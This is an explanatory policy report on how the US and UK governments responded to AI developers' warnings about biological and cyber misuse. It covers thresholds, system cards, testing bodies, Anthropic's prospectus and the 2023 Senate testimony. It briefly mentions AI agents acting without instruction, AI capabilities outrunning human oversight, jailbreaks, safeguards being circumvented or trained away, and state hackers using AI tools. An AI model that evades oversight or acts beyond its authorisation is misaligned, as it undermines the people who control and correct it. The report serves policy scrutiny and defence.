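# Government responses to AI developers' warnings about biological and cyber misuse

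## What the warnings are and what governments can do about them

Since 2023, developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have warned governments that people could use these models to build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They have done so in testimony, private briefings, technical reports and a share prospectus, and officials have responded to the warnings in very different ways.

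On 7 April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that on the same day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered Wall Street leaders at the Treasury to make sure that banks were protecting their systems. The US government has acted more slowly on biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two to three years AI could let many more people carry out a large-scale biological attack. One defence is synthesis screening, in which sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA check what customers order and who they are. By mid-November 2026 Congress had not required it, and two screening bills were pending.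 The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a White House policy issued on 5 November applies only to people and organisations that take federal research money.

The comparison is imperfect. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the gathering on television and said the bankers were already in town for other meetings. Telling banks about a risk also takes little effort and binds nobody, while a screening law needs votes in both chambers, an agency to write the rules and a way to punish sellers who ignore them.

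### Two kinds of misuse

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. An AI agent that breaks into a system nobody told it to attack is a separate problem.

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, materials and laboratory skill. A general-purpose AI model can supply knowledge by explaining published methods, drawing together scattered papers and answering a novice's follow-up questions. It cannot supply pathogens or DNA, so a person still has to get an order past a seller's checks or find a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that prints DNA in the laboratory. A model can help indirectly with obtaining materials. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported that researchers from six universities had warned earlier that year that current AI models can create genetic sequences that evade screening software.

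Laboratory skill is hard to teach through text. Keeping a culture alive and uncontaminated takes practice, and much of what a trained technician does is never written down. A model can still provide coaching, for instance by suggesting why a step failed. A central dispute about biological risk is how far such coaching can replace practice, and a model's good answers to written questions do not settle it.

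*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) lists AI uplift in biological knowledge, AI-enabled biological design, cheaper DNA synthesis and sequencing, and laboratory automation, and argues that together these open up capabilities once limited to state programmes. Biological design often relies on specialised AI systems rather than chatbots, so a chatbot's safeguards do not prevent misuse of a design tool that someone else has released. A Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used one of these specialised systems to design a synthetic virus. Bettelheim and Owens also cite an Institute for Security and Technology poll of over 100 national security specialists, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The poll records informed opinion, and the 70% figure does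 not separate those who think AI already increases the risk from those who expect it to.

In a cyberattack, the attacker first finds a flaw in a piece of software. If the people who could fix the flaw do not know about it, it is called a zero-day vulnerability, and no patch exists. The attacker then writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain access. A complete attack also requires choosing targets, moving through a network, stealing or locking up data, and staying unnoticed.

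By June 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, AI models had proved able to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, some decades old, and had produced working exploits for some flaws far faster than people could. Google's threat analysts had identified an attacker using an AI-developed technique against an unpublished vulnerability, and researchers had documented attacks in which AI did large parts of the work with little human oversight. The firm also cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89% in one year. This increase reflects attackers' adoption of AI tools but doesn't measure how many of the attacks would have failed without them.

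British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which took some services offline. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that the authorities had not yet determined who was responsible.

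Both defenders and attackers start by looking for flaws in software, so a model that can find a flaw for a bank's security team to patch can also find it for a criminal gang to exploit. British officials used frontier AI in a series of internal hackathons to find over 400 flaws in public-sector software, which they then had patched, according to government figures reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In a speech reported in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said two government pilots had identified and addressed more than a thousand vulnerabilities. He also said the government's central monitoring service had cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

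The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI discovery of vulnerabilities protects key services only where the affected systems can be identified and fixes deployed. A hospital that updates its software once a quarter, for example, gains little from the discovery of a flaw until its next update. Even so, officials can start acting on a cyber warning the same week, whereas biological threats have no equivalent of a software patch that can be deployed within days.

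### How developers and testers describe the danger

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using only the tools they already had. Suppose 5 in 100 novices could complete a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 15 in 100 could do it if they also had a model. The uplift can be described as ten percentage points or as a tripling, though the tripling sounds more alarming. An expert who would have succeeded without the model gets no uplift.

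Nobody can measure uplift just by asking a model questions. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, worked with the US government's testing unit on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that are dual-use, meaning they have both harmless and harmful applications. Its research lead said the aim was to learn how much uplift a novice can get. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that roughly 30 frontier models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best about 67%. Those scores measure what the models know, but not what a novice could do with the answers. The test did expose a weakness, because the models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as dual-use.

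A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by a developer or a law, that calls for stronger protections. A developer might set one at the point where a model can seriously help someone with basic scientific training make a known weapon. Developers publish these thresholds and the protections tied to them in a safety framework. Governments can also set thresholds. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 required agencies to devise a classified test of cyber ability and decide the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

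Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. Anthropic's most recent models, for example, restrict biological research queries that people could misuse, and the company at first gave only a small group of organisations access to Mythos.

The developer reports its findings in a system card, a document of test results and risk ratings published with the model. A card might show how well the model solved virology problems and why the developer judged it to be below the biological threshold. The developer has usually chosen the tests and drawn the conclusions itself. A government or outside body can check those conclusions through pre-deployment testing, in which it examines a model before general release. British testers were examining Google's Gemini 4 Argon this way in October 2026.

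### CAISI and UK AISI

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration announced the change to CAISI in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an executive order directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It was called CAISI during most of the events relevant here.

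CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to lead unclassified evaluations of demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This remit does not let it demand a model or delay a release. NIST has announced that CAISI also assesses foreign systems, including several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

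Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the center, CAISI, had an allocation of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It still issues guidance, including ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction, which it released with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others expect the unit to gain standing and perhaps money, and both could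 happen.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests, but note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee likewise concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and government testers disagree about safety. The committee also found that the UK lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment.

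This dependence had already caused trouble in September 2026, when the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. UK AISI wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and on 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any such arrangement is.

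The institute has most influence through its advice. When Burnham spoke to the parliamentary committee on 30 November, he quoted from de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, in which the institute's two directors gave their view that AI capabilities could outrun human oversight. Their concern was control of AI systems more than misuse, but the advice went directly from the institute that tests the systems to the head of government.

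### Four kinds of warning

How officials can check a developer's warning depends on its type. Some warnings are forecasts about models that do not exist yet, such as Amodei's in 2023. Nobody can test a forecast when it is made, so officials have to judge the reasoning and the person offering it. Other warnings are ratings, in which the developer tests an existing model and states whether it crosses a threshold. Outside testers can repeat those tests if they have the model, the right expertise and enough time.

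A report of misuse describes something people have already done or tried to do. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five potential instances of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved gain-of-function research, in which scientists enhance a pathogen to study it. Anthropic holds the account records and acknowledged that intent is difficult to determine. Bettelheim and Owens reported that it presented the cases as evidence of research efforts, associated with states of concern, that routinely get around its access controls, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude." An official who summarized the disclosure as "five bioweapons cases" would be overstating Anthropic's claim.

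A developer can also ask for a specific law. OpenAI came close in 2026 when it appealed to policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, though that is a smaller request than a new legal duty. The DNA synthesis industry offers a clearer example. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Secretary to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market, and they have an interest in it because firms that screen now compete with firms that avoid the expense. Officials have reason to examine that interest, but it does not make screening a bad idea. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, says industry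 support has helped give the policy momentum, but lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, among the policy's risks.

### The scale of responses

Governments have seven broad responses open to them, listed here from the weakest constraint on a developer to the strongest.

1. Note the warning. Officials hear testimony or commission a study, as President Trump did when he asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks.
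2. Pass it on. Bessent and Powell did this with the banks.
3. Test it. CAISI or UK AISI examines the model and compares its own results with the developer's.
4. Strengthen defences. Agencies patch software, stock medical supplies or tighten controls on materials. Under the June 2026 order, CISA must issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems.
5. Ask for voluntary steps. The same order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to covered frontier models and expressly disclaims any licensing regime.
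6. Require disclosure. A law obliges developers to publish their safety frameworks or report serious incidents.
7. Restrict a model. A government limits who may use it or forces its withdrawal, as a US export order did in June 2026 when it took two Anthropic models offline.

A higher number on the scale does not mean more protection. Patching 400 flaws may prevent more harm than a disclosure law if nobody reads the reports it requires. Synthesis screening is hard to place on the scale because it counts as a defence and imposes nothing on AI developers, but can impose strict rules on others. Under the November policy, researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

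It can also be unclear whether a government is asking or requiring. Davis Wright Tremaine questioned whether the government might use its early-access period to impose "soft mandates" on developers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration completed its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, so outsiders would find that hard to judge.

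### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to every warning, whether it concerned a virus or a bank's software:

- Who warned whom? A chief executive who briefs a Treasury secretary reaches someone able to act that day, while a company that publishes a report may reach no one in particular.
- In what document? Sworn testimony, a system card and a prospectus carry different legal risks for a company that overstates or understates a danger.
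- Who checked the claim? The answer may be a government tester, an outside researcher or only the developer itself.
- What did the government do, and how fast? The count starts on the day officials received the warning, where the date is known, and otherwise on the day of publication.
- Was anyone bound? If so, it matters whether the duty fell on the developer, on a government agency or on a third party such as a DNA seller, and what happens to those who ignore it.

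## How the warnings are worded in system cards and a share prospectus

Developers seldom write that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and more often write that they cannot rule it out. An official who reads that phrase needs to know which tests led to it and what the developer would have written if the results had been worse.

### From a threshold to "cannot rule out"

The process starts with a threshold written into the developer's safety framework. In May 2025, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained a threshold named CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. STEM stands for science,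 technology, engineering and mathematics, so the threshold concerns people with some technical education but no specialist training.

Developers cannot directly test whether a model would help novices make a weapon, because they would have to give novices the model and wait to see whether they succeeded. Instead, they ask the model written questions about virology, have biologists grade its advice, or run trials in which volunteers plan a project with or without its help. These tasks are easier than helping a novice in the laboratory, so a model that does poorly on them would almost certainly do poorly there too. Developers can therefore rule the capability out when a model scores low.

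High scores are harder to interpret than low ones. Suppose a developer clears any model that scores below 50% on a set of virology questions. One model scores 30% and is cleared, but its successor scores 80%. The developer still doesn't know whether the successor could guide a novice to a working weapon, and it can't use this test to rule that out. It has to find a harder test or, for now, treat the successor as though it had crossed the capability threshold.

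Developers usually apply safeguards when they are unsure whether a model needs them, because missing safeguards could contribute to mass deaths, while unnecessary ones use computing power and annoy scientists who ask harmless questions. Anthropic therefore applies its stronger protections to models that have crossed the CBRN-3 threshold and to "those for which crossing the threshold has not been ruled out". An official cannot tell from the protections alone whether a model has crossed the threshold.

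### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had not used before. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* describes tighter cybersecurity, systems that detect and refuse harmful requests, and defences against jailbreaks, techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations as they happen and block dangerous answers, provided much of the protection.

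Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models in internal tests of advising novices on biological weapons. In one such trial, described in the model's system card, volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. This is substantial uplift in planning, but the trial did not require volunteers to grow or handle any biological material.

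Kaplan said of the verdict, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," but added that it was close enough that Anthropic could not rule the risk out. In the same interview he said someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested this might be possible. Both remarks fit the evidence, but an official who heard only one would come away with a very different warning depending on which it was.

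Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, according to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures*. It also said that Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, did not need the tighter controls. Anthropic therefore did not apply the precaution automatically to every new model, since it could still clear one through testing.

In its safeguards report, Anthropic wrote that the possibility of AI helping individuals obtain and use such weapons "remains uncertain and not yet empirically established". It said that nobody could yet reliably quantify the risk. Its protections focused on people who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it acknowledged that they were weaker against anyone who needed only a little guidance. It also conceded that others could interpret its standard more strictly than it had. TIME pointed out that Anthropic itself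 judged whether it had complied with its policy, and that a breach carried no outside penalty beyond harm to its reputation.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI made a similar judgement eight weeks later, on 17 July, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. It treated the product as "High" in biology and chemistry. Under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to people with a basic technical background in creating known biological or chemical threats.

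In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could "meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for High capability. It applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. The evidence again came from substitute tests, including written questions about biological threats and laboratory troubleshooting problems.

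High and CBRN-3 use different baselines, though they look similar. OpenAI measured help against the tools people had in 2021, before capable chatbots were widely available. Anthropic's safeguards report measured harm against the tools of 2023, when such chatbots were already on the market. A model no better than a good 2023 chatbot could therefore count as giving uplift by OpenAI's measure but not by Anthropic's. OpenAI used the "cannot rule out" wording again in August 2026, about whether GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI's top cyber rating.

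### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that a model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons.

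Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two names refer to one underlying model, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release. Anthropic wrote that it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors."

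These statements are compatible because a model can help experts significantly without being able to replace them. A state-backed laboratory with 20 trained virologists might use the model to finish a year-long project in four months. It would gain significant uplift, but the model would not have replaced any of the virologists. CB-2 concerns whether a group without such people could use the model in their place. However, a model comes closer to replacing experts as it takes over more of their tasks, and there is no obvious line between helping an expert and replacing one.

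Anthropic had earlier described a higher level of danger in different terms. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that in March 2025 the company said it would add security protections if it found that a model could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical and biological weapons. Under that wording, the June 2026 finding about well-resourced actors might have counted as crossing the threshold. The two texts define the actors and the help differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that Anthropic relaxed its standard, but "threshold not crossed" may not mean the same thing in each year's card.

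Small changes of verb also suggest that Anthropic's confidence grew. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold. In June 2026 it "treated" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and in September it judged that Mythos 5.1 has them. It remained hesitant about CB-2, and held its September judgment "with some uncertainty". It also judged, again with uncertainty, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons.

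The June card also cites outside testing by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to support Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research. This testing was not an independent check on the conclusion about biological risk, though a hurried reader could take it as one.

### Anthropic's S-1, October 2026

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to buyers. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft on 1 June. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) publicly on 26 October, as a preliminary prospectus with the share price still blank.

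The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus begin on page 26. They fill 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for its rival SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic, 50,400 for Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Most of Anthropic's list has nothing to do with weapons and covers computing contracts, chip supplies, lawsuits, a small number of large customers and the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

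Anthropic told investors that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want to make biological, chemical or similarly dangerous weapons, and that it expects the same of future models (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Anthropic does not name a model, test or threshold in this passage. The wording is blunter than in the June and September system cards but adds little for an official who has read them.

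**Cyberattacks.** The cyber passage describes a capability and known attacks, whereas the biological passage describes a capability and the harm the company fears. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company wrote that attackers had already used AI in high-profile attacks to find vulnerabilities, generate malware and evade detection, and that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. It also said that in September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against roughly 30 targets.

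Anthropic conceded that its safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have circumvented them and may do so again. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that, according to the filing, Anthropic's classifiers could be outdated or accidentally disabled, and its checks on customers vary with how they get access. Nolan quotes a further warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

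Anthropic had disclosed a real case of "inadvertently disabled" safeguards in a risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate a model's answers, from May 2025, the month of the ASL-3 activation, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors could not have stopped even a CB-1 threat actor. These figures are not evidence that any of the contractors sought help with a weapon.

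### Who reads each document, and what an error costs

Anthropic issued the system card and the prospectus within five months of each other, but wrote them for different readers and under different legal pressures. The table also includes the safety framework and developers' reports on misuse they have caught.

| Document | Main readers | Legal duty | Penalty for error | Incentive to overstate or understate |
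|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Customers, researchers, officials | Began as a voluntary policy; some state and EU laws now demand one | Mainly lost reputation, with fines under some newer laws | Overstate the strength of the commitments; understate the room to change them |
| System card | Researchers, customers, officials | Began as a voluntary practice; some of the same laws now demand parts of it | Mainly lost reputation, with fines under some newer laws | Overstate danger to look powerful or careful; understate it to avoid costly safeguards or delay |
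| Misuse report | Security teams, other developers, governments | Mostly voluntary | Mainly lost reputation | Overstate the threat to show vigilance; understate how long the misuse went unnoticed |
| S-1 | Investors and the SEC | Federal securities law | Investors can sue, and the SEC can take action | Overstate the number of risks to avoid lawsuits; understate their severity to sell shares |

Securities law encourages companies to list many risks, because omitting one can expose them to lawsuits, while including an unnecessary one only makes the document longer. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a registration statement that contains a false statement of an important fact or omits one that it should have contained. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a misused model caused a disaster and the share price collapsed, the buyers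 would have a stronger case if the registration statement had not mentioned that risk.

Specific warnings also help a company defend its optimistic forecasts, because courts are less likely to find a forecast misleading when a clear caution accompanied it. The SEC's rules mildly discourage long risk sections. They call for concision, discourage generic risks and require a short summary when the section runs past 15 pages, but they set no maximum length. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, said that companies commonly disclose sprawling sets of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

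Anthropic had another reason to be thorough, because its executives had warned about AI for years and a prospectus that left those dangers out would have been hard to explain in court. Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company warns investors its public statements about AI "may be used against us in litigation".

### What an official can infer from the list

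The most useful statements in a risk section are usually about the past. Courts have let investors sue companies that presented a risk as merely possible when it had already happened, as a federal appeals court did in 2023 in a case against Facebook over misused user data. Lawyers therefore have reason to write "have been circumvented" when someone has got round a safeguard. An official can reasonably conclude that Anthropic and its advisers believed, and were prepared to defend, the claims that its best models have shown capabilities relevant to weapons, that people have got round its safeguards, and that attackers have used AI in serious cyberattacks.

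An official can learn much less from "may" and "could", which cover both events that the company expects next month and events that it considers barely conceivable. The number of pages does not measure danger either. SpaceX also develops AI models, and its shorter list does not show that they are safer. A risk section does not rank a biological attack against a chip shortage by likelihood, and an official cannot tell from a sentence about "meaningful assistance" how many more people could now succeed.

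An official also cannot assume that the SEC has checked the claims. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard notice that neither the commission nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff review whether investors are getting the information the law requires. They don't test models for biological uplift, and receiving the filing gives them no reason to pass it to an agency that does. A health or security official who wanted to act on the passage about weapons would have to return to the system card and then ask Anthropic for the results behind it.

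### Do precaution and boilerplate hide the danger?

Critics object that "cannot rule out" covers too wide a range. A developer could use the phrase for a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous and for one with a 60% chance. If successive cards repeat it, officials may stop paying attention just as the evidence gets stronger. The developer also decides when its evidence is good enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained about this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his post on the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy: "They decide what is a good argument." In the policy, Anthropic says that it will publish risk reports with some redactions and aims to have credible outside parties review them, but it does not guarantee that review.

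Critics disagree about whether the wording exaggerates or understates the danger. The National (2026) reports accusations that AI companies generate panic to show how powerful their models are, and quotes a social media user who complained that nobody can verify Anthropic's claims. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company plays the danger down "quite a lot" in the prospectus to sound like a normal business. The filing gives his view some support, because in its best-known sentence, on "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Anthropic reports concerns raised by people inside and outside the company and does not state its own estimate.

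Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects instead that the prospectus describes harm to the public as a possible cost to shareholders. A reader learns that an attack could damage Anthropic's brand, but little about who else would be harmed. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against the interests of the people it affects, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served them. His statement would build on that duty, though his draft topics concern overreliance on AI and lost skills more than weapons.

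The developers answer that certainty would come too late. Kaplan told TIME that when Anthropic is unsure whether it can rule out helping a novice terrorist, it prefers to "bias towards caution", and that it could lower the protections if later tests cleared the model. On this view, developers use the rating to decide which safeguards to switch on, and they can do that even when nobody can state the probability. This is a good defence of the safeguards but a weaker one of the wording, because a developer can apply the same protections and still publish how close the model came, which tests it passed and what result would change the rating.

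Developers also point out that the precautions cost them money. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the classifiers against biological weapons came to nearly 5% of the total cost of running some models and cut into the company's margins, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026). When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic admitted that its cautious settings would sometimes block harmless requests and frustrate users. The expense doesn't prove that the danger is real. A company that wanted only publicity could have issued the warnings without paying for classifiers, but Anthropic also courts business customers by emphasising safety, and a reputation for care may earn back more than the classifiers cost.

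## The 2023 warnings about biology and the Biden executive order

On 25 July 2023, Amodei gave a forecast about biological weapons in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Nearly two years later, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out a dangerous capability in Claude Opus 4.

### What Amodei told the senators

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) wrote that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had studied whether AI could supply this knowledge, and he reported that the models of the day could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He warned of a substantial risk that, if progress continued at the same pace, AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers put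 guardrails in place.

That last condition makes the forecast hard to test. If no AI-assisted attack happened by 2026, that could be because the safeguards worked or because nobody capable tried.

Amodei was more specific about dates when Senator Josh Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do. He said he would target 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", according to the official hearing record, *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

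He based the forecast on the growth of computing power. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates multiply to roughly 6 to 20 times a year. That growth was good reason to expect better models, but nobody had shown how much computing power a model needs before it can coach a novice through a failed experiment.

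### The study behind the testimony

The day after the hearing, Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a short account of its research. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Over six months, Anthropic and leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing the company's model through an interface without the public product's monitoring. The model rarely gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level in most areas, but did so more often in others. Larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone, but that the effect was "likely small today".

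Anthropic did not publish the questions, the scores, the number of experts or the steps on which the model had helped, so outsiders could not check its conclusion. It called the details highly sensitive, a reasonable concern because a list of those steps would also help an attacker. In July 2023 Anthropic had expert judgements about uplift but had published no measurement of it. It said an important future experiment would be to measure how much faster people could work towards harm with a model than with a search engine.

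Amodei offered to brief any interested senator privately. He said that Anthropic had already briefed a number of US officials and that all of them found the results disquieting.

Senators from both parties expressed alarm about AI, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). They also spent much of the hearing on election deepfakes, Taiwan's chip factories and the pay of Kenyan contractors. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, at one point described the danger as a superhuman AI that might develop a pandemic virus on its own, whereas Amodei worried mainly about people misusing the technology.

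Amodei asked for a law requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside experts and government specialists. He also wanted more money for NIST to develop the tests. Blumenthal said he wanted to use the hearing to write enforceable laws. Hawley was less hopeful, saying the Senate had talked a great deal about Big Tech without voting on meaningful legislation. Congress had passed no testing requirement by the time President Biden left office.

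### The voluntary commitments

Seven companies had made promises to the White House four days before the hearing. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In the commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to test models internally and with outside experts, and to examine how a model might make weapons easier to develop or help someone find and exploit software flaws. They also agreed to protect unreleased models from theft, work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments, and publish reports on major new models.

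The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. Companies had to publish their tests of dangerous capabilities only as far as they could do so responsibly, so they could withhold the results officials most needed to see. Companies faced no penalty for breaking a commitment. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments at the hearing but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

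The White House described the voluntary commitments as a first step towards binding rules. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policy, records that the administration announced on the same day that it was developing an executive order. Amodei's later testimony therefore did not start that work. Anthropic's earlier private briefings may have influenced it, but the public record does not show how much.

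### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, 97 days after the hearing. Its definition of "dual-use foundation model", one of its central terms, closely matches Amodei's warning. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applies the term to large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or acquire biological and other weapons, or by enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically.

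A model could meet this definition even if its developer had added safeguards. In annotations for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Paul Scharre explained that anyone able to modify a model can often train its safeguards away for a few hundred dollars (CNAS (2023)).

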